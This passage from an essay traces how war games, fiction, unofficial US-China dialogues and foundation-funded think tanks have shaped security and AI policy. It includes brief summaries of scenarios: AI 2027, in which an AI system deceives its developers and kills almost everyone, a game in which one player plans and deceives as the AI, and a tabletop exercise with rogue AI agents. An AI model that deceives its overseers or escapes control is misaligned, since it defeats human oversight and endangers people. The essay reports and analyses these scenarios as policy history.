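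The number of people each patient infects matters a great deal because the growth compounds. If each patient infects ten others, 3,000 cases lead to 30,000, then 300,000, then 3 million, but at three infections per patient the same three steps lead to 81,000.

Several experts thought three infections per patient was closer to the truth. Michael Lane, who had run the smallpox eradication programme at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told Scientific American in *Uncertain Threat* that patients rarely infected more than two or three people. They did not become infectious until they had symptoms, and by then most felt too ill to leave their beds. Lane called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that doctors would fail to isolate them. A CDC team, Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001), also assumed three infections per patient in *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a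 bioterrorist weapon*. They found that quarantine and vaccination together could stop an outbreak that began with 100 people after about 4,200 cases, and that 40 million doses of vaccine should be enough.

The medical anthropologist Ronald Barrett (2006), in *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972*, objected to the choice of Yugoslavia. Kosovo had 5 per cent of the country's people but 71 per cent of the cases, and the government had long neglected its clinics and roads. In some villages up to 30 per cent of people were unvaccinated. Even there the virus spread erratically. The pilgrim who brought it home infected none of the 37 passengers on his bus or the 21 people in his household. Barrett thinks the outbreak mostly showed what happens when a government neglects public health in a poor region, and the players heard nothing about this.

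The designers had some evidence for a transmission rate of ten. Few Americans had been vaccinated since 1972, and smallpox had never spread through such a mobile population with so little immunity. In 1970 one patient with a cough infected 19 people in a German hospital, including a visitor who had only stepped into the lobby. A rate of ten was therefore possible at the start of an outbreak, but it is much harder to defend for several rounds of infection after doctors have begun isolating patients.

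### The smallpox campaign of 2002–03

On 13 December 2002, President Bush announced that the United States would vaccinate troops and then civilian health workers against smallpox, a disease that no longer existed outside laboratories. Officials planned to vaccinate about half a million health workers in 30 days, but had reached 38,257 when the campaign stalled the following year.

Writers often link the vaccination campaign to Dark Winter through a briefing of Vice President Dick Cheney. Randy Larsen, one of the exercise's designers, did go to the White House, carrying a vial of powder fine enough to inhale, and no security officer asked him about it, according to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *A growing consensus U.S. unprepared for bioterrorism*. Barrett writes that such briefings won support for the campaign, but for this he cites only SourceWatch, a website that tracks lobbying.

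There is better evidence of influence, though all of it is indirect. Press reports said that Cheney favoured vaccinating widely before any attack, and Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, referred to the exercise several times. Two people closely linked to the exercise also joined the health department: D. A. Henderson, who had founded the Johns Hopkins centre, and Jerome Hauer, who had played the head of FEMA. Both were senior health officials by the summer of 2002, when they publicly suggested vaccinating half a million people. The government's expert committee on vaccines had just recommended a programme that its chairman estimated would cover no more than 20,000.

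However, the half-million figure was based on the number of hospitals, not on Dark Winter's rate of infection. The chairman later explained that sick people would go to the nearest hospital, so every hospital needed some vaccinated staff. About 5,100 hospitals with roughly 100 workers each comes to 510,000. Henderson also opposed vaccinating the general public, because the vaccine would injure some people. If the exercise had simply frightened officials into the campaign, Henderson, its best-known expert, would probably have wanted more people vaccinated.

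Rose interviewed nearly twenty health officials and advisers for *How Did the Smallpox Vaccination Program Come About?* (2006). They consistently connected the White House's concern about smallpox with Iraq, which the administration expected to fight and suspected of having biological weapons. Some said Cheney's office saw vaccination partly as a deterrent, since an enemy gains little from a disease to which its target is immune. Rose credits Dark Winter with publicising the weaknesses of the health system, but found hardly any documents on how the White House decided. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) also found little information about high-level decisions.

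The order of events suggests that Dark Winter had a limited effect. The government had ordered 40 million doses of new smallpox vaccine before the exercise. In November 2001, five months after it, the CDC's smallpox adviser said the strategy did not include vaccinating front-line health workers in advance. By then the 11 September attacks and the anthrax letters had occurred. The health department's biodefence spending then rose about tenfold in a year. Inglesby himself, quoted by History News Network, credits both the exercises and the memory of those attacks with persuading Congress to act.

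Dark Winter most likely made smallpox the example officials thought of when they became afraid of biological weapons, so it drew their attention and perhaps changed their beliefs. It also helped people who had a plan get taken seriously, but war with Iraq explains the 2002 decision to vaccinate better than the exercise does.

The smallpox vaccination campaign failed among nurses and doctors who had not taken part in the exercise. They had to weigh a vaccine with known side effects against a threat that the government would not describe. Many worried about who would pay if the vaccine made them ill. In March 2003, reports of heart problems among the newly vaccinated put off many more.

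### The SIGMA games

Officials may also take part in an exercise, see their plan fail and carry it out anyway. From 1962, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran the SIGMA war games on Vietnam at the Pentagon. In the two games of 1964, one team played the American government and another North Vietnam. The main question was whether gradually heavier bombing would make the North stop supporting the war in the South.

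In both games, the team playing North Vietnam kept sending men south, and the American team had to choose between backing down and fighting a much larger war. The players in the September game included McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force. Sustained bombing of the North began the following March. American combat troops landed within days, and by 1968 more than half a million American troops were in Vietnam.

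Officials had an easy reason to discount the result, since the "North Vietnamese" were Americans guessing how Hanoi would behave. Some intelligence analysts had reached the same conclusion without a game, and that made little difference either. The bigger obstacle was probably that SIGMA gave Johnson no attractive alternative. He feared being blamed for losing South Vietnam, and the games only suggested that a middle course between leaving and a major war would not work. Players in Dark Winter, by contrast, asked for vaccine and plans, which Congress could simply pay for.

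SIGMA is poor evidence that war games predict well, because people remember the games that turned out to be right, just as they remember the letters to presidents that worked.

### Whether designers build in their conclusions

Critics of exercises argue that the designers decide the outcome and then present it as a discovery. Dark Winter is the obvious example, because its designers already believed that the country had too little vaccine and wrote a story in which the vaccine ran out. Barrett adds that the background briefings strongly implied that Iraq was behind the attack, which was a political claim as well as part of the story. After the exercise, Hamre told a congressional hearing that it had "frightening qualities of being real".

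Robot Insurgency has the same weakness. The organisers told players that AI agents were loose all over the world, and the players then asked for a private line to Beijing and a way to fight the agents. Those requests make sense given the premise, but they aren't evidence that the premise is likely.

Designers usually reply that they are looking for gaps, and that an exercise in which everything goes well reveals none. Smith and colleagues describe games as a way to explore a problem when nobody yet knows which factors matter. They present the players' requests as subjects for further research and possible investment, not as a forecast. The reply is good but incomplete. The United States really did have a limited stock of vaccine in 2001, and federal and state officials did disagree about who commanded the National Guard. Those findings would have held even if the scenario had assumed that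 each patient infected three people instead of ten.

The reply works less well for conclusions about scale. How much vaccine to buy, or how many people to expose to its side effects, depends on numbers the designers chose. An official who hears about an exercise second-hand, in a twenty-minute briefing with a frightening video, is unlikely to learn which conclusions depend on those numbers. Designers could largely fix this by rerunning the scenario with a milder assumption and reporting both results.

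### Films, novels and AI 2027

In a story, the author decides both what happens and how the characters respond, so a story can't test a plan. It can still reach a leader who would never read a technical report, as the novel *The Cobra Event* reached President Clinton.

President Reagan spent the evening of 4 June 1983 at Camp David watching *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. A few days later he described the plot at a meeting and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey told him a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers that gave the National Security Agency a leading role. Congress thought this gave a spy agency too much power over civilian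 systems, and in 1987 it moved much of the work to the National Bureau of Standards.

The film drew attention and led to a changed decision fifteen months later, which is more than most briefings can be shown to have done. But the government had already heard the idea. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had warned in 1967 that outsiders could break into shared computers, and the film's writers had consulted him. Specialists in the Pentagon and the National Security Agency already wanted stronger rules. Reagan's question gave them an opportunity, much as Clinton's interest did for the biologists in 1998.

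The effect of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, is less clear. About 100 million Americans watched it on 20 November 1983. Reagan had seen it in October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He also wrote that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war, a conclusion that both supporters and opponents of his arms build-up could accept. In the same few months, the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner and the Pentagon briefed Reagan on its own plans for nuclear war, so nobody can separate the film's effect from the effects of these events. The director, Nicholas Meyer, has denied the popular story that Reagan sent him a telegram crediting the film after signing a missile treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987.

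Surveys at the time found that *The Day After* made viewers think more about nuclear war but changed few opinions about arms policy. In a survey experiment published in 2018, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had watched more films about armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons, but reminding people of those films before asking their opinion had little effect on most of them. Films may take years to change opinions, or people who already dislike such weapons may be more likely to watch films about them.

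Fiction and exercises often support each other. Before the Iraq war, a commentary on the Belfer Center's website described a scenario in which Saddam Hussein copied a Tom Clancy novel and sent agents to American shopping centres with smallpox in perfume bottles. It then cited the Dark Winter exercise to show how bad such an attack could be. Both scenarios were invented, but former senior officials had taken part in Dark Winter, and it sounded more like evidence.

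*AI 2027* combines the two formats. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three colleagues published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems automate AI research. China steals one of the models. OpenBrain's staff then find signs that their newest system is deceiving them, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and AI kills almost everyone by 2030. In the other, the company slows down and regains control, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

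The writers ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing the story and have since run many more based on it. Players take roles such as the American President, China's leaders and the head of the leading company. One person plays the AI systems, whose aims the other players may not know. That person can plan and deceive, whereas the agents in Robot Insurgency only follow a script. But the game can't test the writers' forecast, because it starts from a world in which that forecast has largely come true.

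Vice President Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Few reports by AI safety researchers have reached such a senior official. In July 2025, the administration published its AI plan, titled *Winning the Race*.

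## Unofficial talks between experts of rival states

In most tabletop exercises, Americans have to guess how China or Russia would behave. In a Track 2 dialogue they can ask, because experts or former officials from the other country are in the room. (Diplomats call ordinary government negotiations Track 1, and use "Track 1.5" for unofficial talks that serving officials attend in a private capacity.)

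### How the talks work

Usually a think tank or university in each country organizes the talks and a foundation pays for them. The two teams meet privately, often in a third country, and include academics, retired officers, former diplomats and sometimes company scientists. Most groups let participants use what they hear but forbid them to reveal who said it.

Governments tolerate these meetings because they can disown them. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in one, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that they give governments "total deniability". An official can learn what wording a Chinese expert would accept without having to propose it, and nobody loses face if the idea is dropped. Edelman adds that serving officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies.

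Ideas from these talks reach governments mostly through personal contacts. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes an American team that met Pentagon officials before a session in May 2024 and planned to see them again afterwards. One participant, a former senior official, said he debriefed old colleagues over a beer and hoped his Chinese counterparts did the same. Officials who like an idea can raise it in formal talks as their own, so outsiders can rarely tell where it came from. The participant also assumed that somebody at every meeting was collecting intelligence, which he didn't mind because a spy's report would reach Beijing faster.

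### Pugwash and the missile treaty

The Pugwash conferences take their name from the Canadian fishing village where 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in July 1957. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had called for such a meeting two years earlier.

By the early 1960s both superpowers were developing missiles to shoot down other missiles. Some American scientists thought these dangerous, although many people considered them harmless because they were defensive. If one side builds a defence, the scientists argued, the other can't be sure how well it works, so it builds more missiles to be certain that some get through. In a crisis, the defended side may also be tempted to strike first, hoping its defence can stop the few missiles its enemy has left. Jack Ruina, who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented this argument at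 a Pugwash conference in India in early 1964. It did not persuade the Soviet participants at first, but a smaller Soviet–American study group kept returning to it.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista examined what followed in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) calls the seminal work on the subject. Evangelista credits Soviet scientists such as Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, with taking the argument home to officials. He also points out that the two political systems treated outside ideas very differently. Few people could reach a Soviet leader, but once a leader accepted an idea, no legislature could block it. In Washington almost anyone could get a hearing, but Congress could still vote the idea down.

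The dates partly support the rival view that Soviet leaders would have changed their position without these discussions. In June 1967, after three years of talks, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put the scientists' case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected it angrily. That September the United States announced that it would build a missile defence. In June 1968, days after the Senate voted to keep paying for it, Moscow said it was ready to discuss limits on both defences and offensive missiles. Adler lists the American lead in technology among Moscow's reasons, and that lead fits this timing better than the scientists' meetings do.

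But an American system might just as easily have led Moscow to build a bigger one of its own. The scientists' argument helps explain why Soviet leaders came to think a treaty limiting defences was good for them. I would not credit either cause alone. American plans probably determined when Moscow negotiated, and the ideas from Pugwash may have affected what it was willing to sign. Kraft and colleagues think Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly, but many of the relevant records are still secret.

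### Velikhov's committee and the seismic stations

Unlike Szilard in 1945, the Soviet fusion physicist Yevgeny Velikhov had access to his country's leader. He accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev on a trip to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser after Gorbachev took power the following March. Three physicists who worked with him tell the story in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026).

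In 1983 President Reagan announced a plan for missile defences in space. In response, Velikhov set up a committee of Soviet scientists, which advised Moscow to rely on cheap countermeasures instead of copying the plan. The committee also wrote an open letter asking American scientists whether they still opposed missile defence. The Federation of American Scientists replied that it did, and the two groups began visiting each other.

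Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, but Reagan would not join him. American opponents of a test ban said nobody could verify one, because a country could explode its bombs in huge underground caverns and make the seismic signal 300 times weaker. Supporters proposed putting instruments close to the test sites and recording higher-frequency vibrations than earthquake researchers normally use. Norwegian recordings from September 1979 show why higher frequencies help. A distant earthquake dominates the trace at low frequencies, but at higher frequencies a Soviet test of only half a kiloton, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb, stands out as a sharp spike.

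At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, proposed that his organisation and the Soviet Academy jointly run seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Velikhov sought government approval over the weekend and signed an agreement. American seismologists working with the group reached Kazakhstan on 9 July and began setting up three stations around the main Soviet test site. Soviet negotiators had resisted large numbers of foreign inspections for decades before this.

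The House of Representatives voted in August 1986 to halt all but the smallest American nuclear tests as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate did not agree until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved and Russia and France had stopped testing. The project may well have helped to win the House vote, but it was only a minor cause of the 1992 law.

Cochran's project also cannot have caused the Soviet moratorium, which began nine months before he made his proposal. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that economic decline left Soviet leaders with little choice but to wind down the Cold War. This explains well why Gorbachev wanted arms control, but not why he let private American scientists work near a test site, which saved no money. Velikhov's position and his American friends explain that decision much better.

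A later case from the same circle is easier to trace. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studied uranium markets, approached the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov. Neff suggested diluting the uranium from surplus warheads and selling it as fuel for power stations. Mikhailov liked the idea, Neff published it in The New York Times, and officials in the Clinton administration took it up. Von Hippel and colleagues report that the resulting deal used up 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, from about 20,000 warheads, and earned Russia roughly $17 billion. It supplied about half the fuel for American reactors over two decades. The proposal offered both governments something they wanted, since Russia badly needed money and the United States feared thefts of uranium.

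### American and Chinese experts on AI

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. According to the South China Morning Post, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister of China, and John Allen, a retired American general who was then Brookings' president, led the first rounds. Colin Kahl, formerly the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, later headed the American team. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, which the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest founded, have funded the dialogue.

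In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), members of both teams describe the first 11 rounds of talks. The teams published nothing for the first few years. Before the early meetings, each side wrote memos on how AI systems can fail. Chris Meserole, one of the founders, thought these memos were the most useful documents. A country has a reason to cut corners on safety if it believes its rival is ignorant of the dangers, and the memos made that belief harder to hold.

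Jacquelyn Schneider, who ran the nuclear crisis game with 580 players, wrote scenarios for the group. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident, and in some later sessions Americans and Chinese played on the same team. When the two sides took turns choosing scenarios, their choices showed what each feared most. The teams also compiled a glossary, published in August 2024. For its first terms, they compared the two governments' existing definitions without trying to agree on shared ones.

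The members never settled their differences over artificial general intelligence. One Chinese member, Lu Chuanying, doubted that current methods would lead to it, but stressed that this was his personal view. His colleague Xiao Qian said that Chinese scientists argued fiercely about the question.

The team that DefenseScoop followed to Thailand focused on weapons accidents. In one of its games, a faulty algorithm causes one country's weapon to kill another country's pilot. Players realised that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the two militaries had already been open about how they tested such systems. The group therefore began drafting standards for testing weapons and investigating accidents. In one discussion, a Chinese official proposed a safety level of 75 per cent. When the Americans objected to the other 25 per cent, he asked whether that meant one dead American. The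 American who told the story wasn't sure whether the official was joking.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are much more public than Brookings' meetings, which makes them easier to assess. Leading scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, have met since October 2023 and issued signed, public statements. In Beijing in March 2024 they called for "red lines", such as a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. The signatures show that some eminent Chinese scientists take loss of control seriously, but not that their government does.

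Companies have also taken part in these talks. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had quietly met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023.

### The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons

In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed at a summit in California that their governments should hold talks on AI. A participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been on the summit's list without Track 2 dialogues, which had made officials comfortable with the subject. This is plausible, but the participant was anonymous and was crediting his own work. Other events may also have prompted the two governments to discuss AI. ChatGPT had been out for nearly a year, and both governments had attended a British summit on AI safety two weeks earlier.

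The official talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) explains that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted to lift controls on chip exports. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that, according to four people who were there, the Chinese dismissed runaway AI as almost theoretical. The two sides' differing accounts of the 2023 agreement had been a warning sign. Brookings noted that the White House referred to addressing the risks of advanced AI, while China's state news agency mentioned only a dialogue.

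The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue casts some doubt on the claim that unofficial talks prepare the way for official ones. After almost five years of the dialogue, the US and Chinese governments still arrived at their official meeting with different agendas. Ryan Hass, who has taken part in the dialogue since it began, called the official meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation.

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

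The Brookings and Tsinghua teams agreed before the two presidents did that humans must control and be responsible for the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported their agreement in the spring of 2024. After the summit, Kahl said the team was proud that the presidents had endorsed the principle.

The American government did not need the dialogue for this idea, though, because its own nuclear policy had required human control since 2022. Well before the summit, the Deccan Herald reported that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said publicly that the White House would seek a global accord on the subject. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Sullivan recalls that the statement took more than a year to negotiate because China distrusts American proposals to reduce risk and Russia had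 opposed similar language elsewhere. He calls Track 2 talks valuable but no substitute for direct contact between governments.

If the unofficial talks made a difference, they probably did so in Beijing. A Chinese official wondering whether the American wording hid a trap could ask Fu Ying's team, which had discussed it for years. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether any official did. Records of who briefed the foreign ministry, and when, would answer that question, but China is unlikely to release them.

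The statement also required little of either country. Brookings points out that it was not a formal agreement, and neither country was known to be planning to let AI launch nuclear weapons. The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the AI systems that might warn a president of an attack that isn't happening.

### The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks on AI, but it showed little interest until the spring of 2026. Anthropic's hacking model Mythos then alarmed both governments, and officials began discussing an emergency channel before Trump went to Beijing in May. At the summit there, the two leaders agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

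In September Xi visited Washington. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the leaders had set up the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The White House also said both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese foreign ministry kept calling it AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he would rather not share its lead.

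The two governments did not announce which incidents they would report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Even a well-designed channel fails if one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

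The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would go well beyond the 2024 statement, but the claim rests on Bessent's account in a television interview. The Chinese wording, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is vaguer. Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

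Some of these results resemble proposals from people in the unofficial talks. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed by 2024 that humans should oversee weapons that use AI. Scott Singer, who convenes such talks for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wrote just before the May summit that the two governments should start by discussing how to test models for extreme risks. In November Bessent said he expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

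The resemblance is weak evidence, because officials had other sources for all of this. Biden and Xi had already discussed an emergency channel for AI in 2023. Bessent worked on the new one in preparatory meetings with Chinese officials, according to the Greek news site InfoCom. No public account appears to trace any of the 2026 agreements to an unofficial meeting, and several people close to the talks have said that Mythos brought the governments together. Unofficial talks may have supplied some of the details, but fear of Mythos seems to have moved the governments further in a few weeks than the experts had in years.

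### Loyalty, secrecy and the political climate

Experts from a one-party state can seldom attend unofficial talks against the party's wishes, and their careers may depend on what they say there. During the Cold War, critics accused Western scientists at Pugwash of unknowingly serving Soviet foreign policy. Chinese scepticism about artificial general intelligence may be sincere, but it may also be a bargaining position, since a country that seems uninterested in the race can ask for more in return for restraint. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the Geneva talks, doubts that China is as uninterested or as ignorant of the risks as it claims.

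Choosing more independent people would not solve the problem, because they would have nobody in government to report to. Velikhov could get the seismic project approved over a weekend because he was close to Gorbachev. Former American officials also have access to their government, but they probably lose much of it when the other party wins the White House.

The talks depend on secrecy, which also protects them from scrutiny. Most accounts of their success come from participants. Organisers could deposit dated summaries, without speakers' names, in an archive that opens after ten years. Historians could then compare what the experts proposed with what governments later did.

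The talks also become harder when relations between the governments worsen. Xiao Qian said that each new round of American sanctions made the dialogue with Brookings harder. *The U.S.-China Relationship Heads Toward Stabilization* (Thornton and Sparkman, 2026) describes another annual meeting of American and Chinese experts, held just before the May summit, where stabilising the relationship emerged as the most realistic goal. Still, the unofficial talks have been steadier than the official ones. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams met online through the pandemic and were still working in 2026, whereas the governments' dialogue on AI lapsed after a single meeting in 2024 and took two years to revive.

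## Think tanks, funders, fellowships and moves between jobs

Experts who meet foreign counterparts in private still have to persuade somebody in government afterwards. A slower approach is to support people who may later become officials. A foundation pays a research group for several years, often without asking for a particular result. The group's staff study a problem, write proposals and get to know legislators and their aides. When a crisis or an election creates a chance to change policy, the staff have a plan ready, and some of them take government jobs and carry it out.

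### The Nunn–Lugar programme

In 1983 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a large foundation, began a grant programme called Avoiding Nuclear War. Its president, David Hamburg, used the money to revive academic research on arms control and keep American and Soviet experts in contact. For the funder Open Philanthropy, the historian Benjamin Soskis collected participants' accounts of what followed. His *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013) describes Washington dinners and week-long seminars, paid for by Carnegie and other foundations, where researchers met legislators and officials. The MacArthur Foundation made seven grants to the Brookings Institution between 1984 and 1989, the last worth $5 million over five years. With this support, Ashton Carter of Harvard, William Perry of Stanford and John Steinbruner of Brookings developed an approach they called cooperative security, in which the two superpowers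 would help each other secure and reduce their weapons.

The idea became urgent in August 1991, when hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, was at a conference in Budapest. He told Russia Matters he thought Carnegie had sponsored it. He went on to Moscow, met Gorbachev and came home worried about who would control some 27,000 nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union broke up. He and Representative Les Aspin proposed using defence money to provide humanitarian aid, dismantle weapons and convert arms factories to civilian work. Many in Congress considered this foreign aid to an old enemy, and the White House gave it little support. Nunn and Aspin withdrew the proposal on 13 November.

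By then Carter and his Harvard colleagues had finished *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study of how the Soviet Union could lose control of its nuclear weapons. The study covered revolution, secession by the republics and widespread civil disorder, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012), which paid for the work. On 19 November Hamburg brought Carter, Perry and Steinbruner to meet Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator who specialised in foreign policy. Carter briefed them, then stayed behind with three of the senators' aides to draft a bill.

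Two days later Nunn and Lugar invited 16 senators from both parties to a working breakfast, where Carter repeated his briefing. The Senate passed their amendment 86 to 8 on 25 November, twelve days after the earlier proposal had died. President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December, and the Soviet Union dissolved two weeks later. The Senate had voted for $500 million. Congress eventually let the Pentagon move $400 million from its existing accounts, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that criticised the programme as wasteful.

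Some of the people who had proposed the policy then ran it. Carter took charge of the programme as an assistant secretary of defence in the Clinton administration. He and Perry later became secretary of defence, as the Commonwealth Club notes. Bernstein and Wood (2010) recount in *The Origins of Nunn-Lugar and Cooperative Threat Reduction* that Carter went four times between 1994 and 1996 to a missile base at Pervomaysk in Ukraine, where the Soviet Union had aimed hundreds of hydrogen bombs at the United States. By Lugar's count, the programme had eliminated 7,514 warheads by December 2009, along with 768 intercontinental missiles, 651 submarine-launched missiles, 155 bombers, 32 nuclear submarines and 960 tonnes of chemical weapons. Arms treaties already required many of these cuts, so the programme was not solely responsible for them. But the states that inherited the weapons had little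 money to dismantle them.

### How much the Carnegie money mattered

Historians can rarely tell what would have happened to a proposal without an expert's advice, but here a similar proposal had failed less than two weeks earlier, and several senators who had opposed it voted for the new one. Nunn later told a conference, in remarks that the Clinton White House published, that Carter's report had "an astounding effect", and he twice mentioned that Carnegie had financed it. He and Lugar called the vote the most abrupt change of Senate opinion they had seen. Carter, Perry and one of the aides who drafted the bill also published accounts, which agree on most points.

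Other things had changed besides Carter's briefing. Lugar brought Republican support. The new bill was narrower and left out the conversion of arms factories, which Congress added the following year. Senators had also heard from four Soviet visitors. One was Viktor Mikhailov, the deputy minister who had heard Thomas Neff's suggestion of uranium sales a few weeks before. He told them that Moscow lacked the money and storage to dismantle its weapons safely. NTI (2012), which Nunn co-founded, credits both the Russians and the American experts with winning senators over. Sara Kutchesfahani, whose doctoral research Soskis draws on, gives the Russians more of the credit for the sense of urgency, and Lugar did much the same in 1999. Carter and Perry admit that some senators voted yes for unrelated reasons, but Nunn had sworn Carter to secrecy about the bargaining.

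Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the study, though almost certainly not as quickly. That seems right, since Nunn already believed in the policy and the study mainly gave him something to show his colleagues. One of Carter's former staff told Kutchesfahani that the experts and the senators might never have connected without their earlier relationships. Carnegie had spent years paying for those relationships, and nobody could have created them in November 1991.

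### Open Philanthropy, CSET and RAND

Open Philanthropy, which published Soskis's history, has since become the best-known funder of work on AI and security. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University $97 million between 2019 and 2021. This was almost all of the centre's funding.

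Jason Matheny, who had previously run the intelligence agencies' research office, founded CSET and directed it until he joined the Biden White House in March 2021. He then recruited Ben Buchanan, who led CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, to the White House, where Buchanan helped design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Buchanan moved under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits. Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government repaid it every month, so taxpayers covered his time in office, although Moskovitz's money had supported CSET.

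Matheny left the White House in 2022 and became head of RAND. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million the next year, according to a letter from Senator Ted Cruz that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* shows that $10.5 million of this came in October 2023, for Matheny to spend as he chose. He divided it among a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for the study of China and a fund for research aimed at policymakers. Open Philanthropy later added $2.5 million, saying that Matheny's work at the intelligence research office, at CSET and in the White House had impressed it. In effect, Open Philanthropy was backing Matheny rather than particular projects, much as Carnegie had backed Carter's circle before anyone knew what it would propose.

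RAND discloses its donors in its publications. In their report on the Robot Insurgency exercise, Smith and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation), Founders Pledge, Longview, DALHAP Investments, Ergo Impact, the Swedish foundation Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute. The report does not list amounts. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings.

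### The Future of Life Institute's partners

Besides campaigning, the Future of Life Institute pays for work by organisations that security officials already know. It has supported the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank that works on nuclear command systems and cybersecurity. It also spent 18 months on a joint project with the Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project physicists founded in 1945.

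The federation (FAS) held roundtables on how AI affects nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks, and then published a report. It launched the report with a gala for more than 200 people at the International Spy Museum in Washington. It gave awards there to Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and to Chris Meserole, a founder of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. An official who distrusts a campaign group may well read a report from a body with eight decades of experience in nuclear policy. In its account of the project, the federation names the institute as its partner but does not state how much money passed between them.

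### The Horizon fellowships

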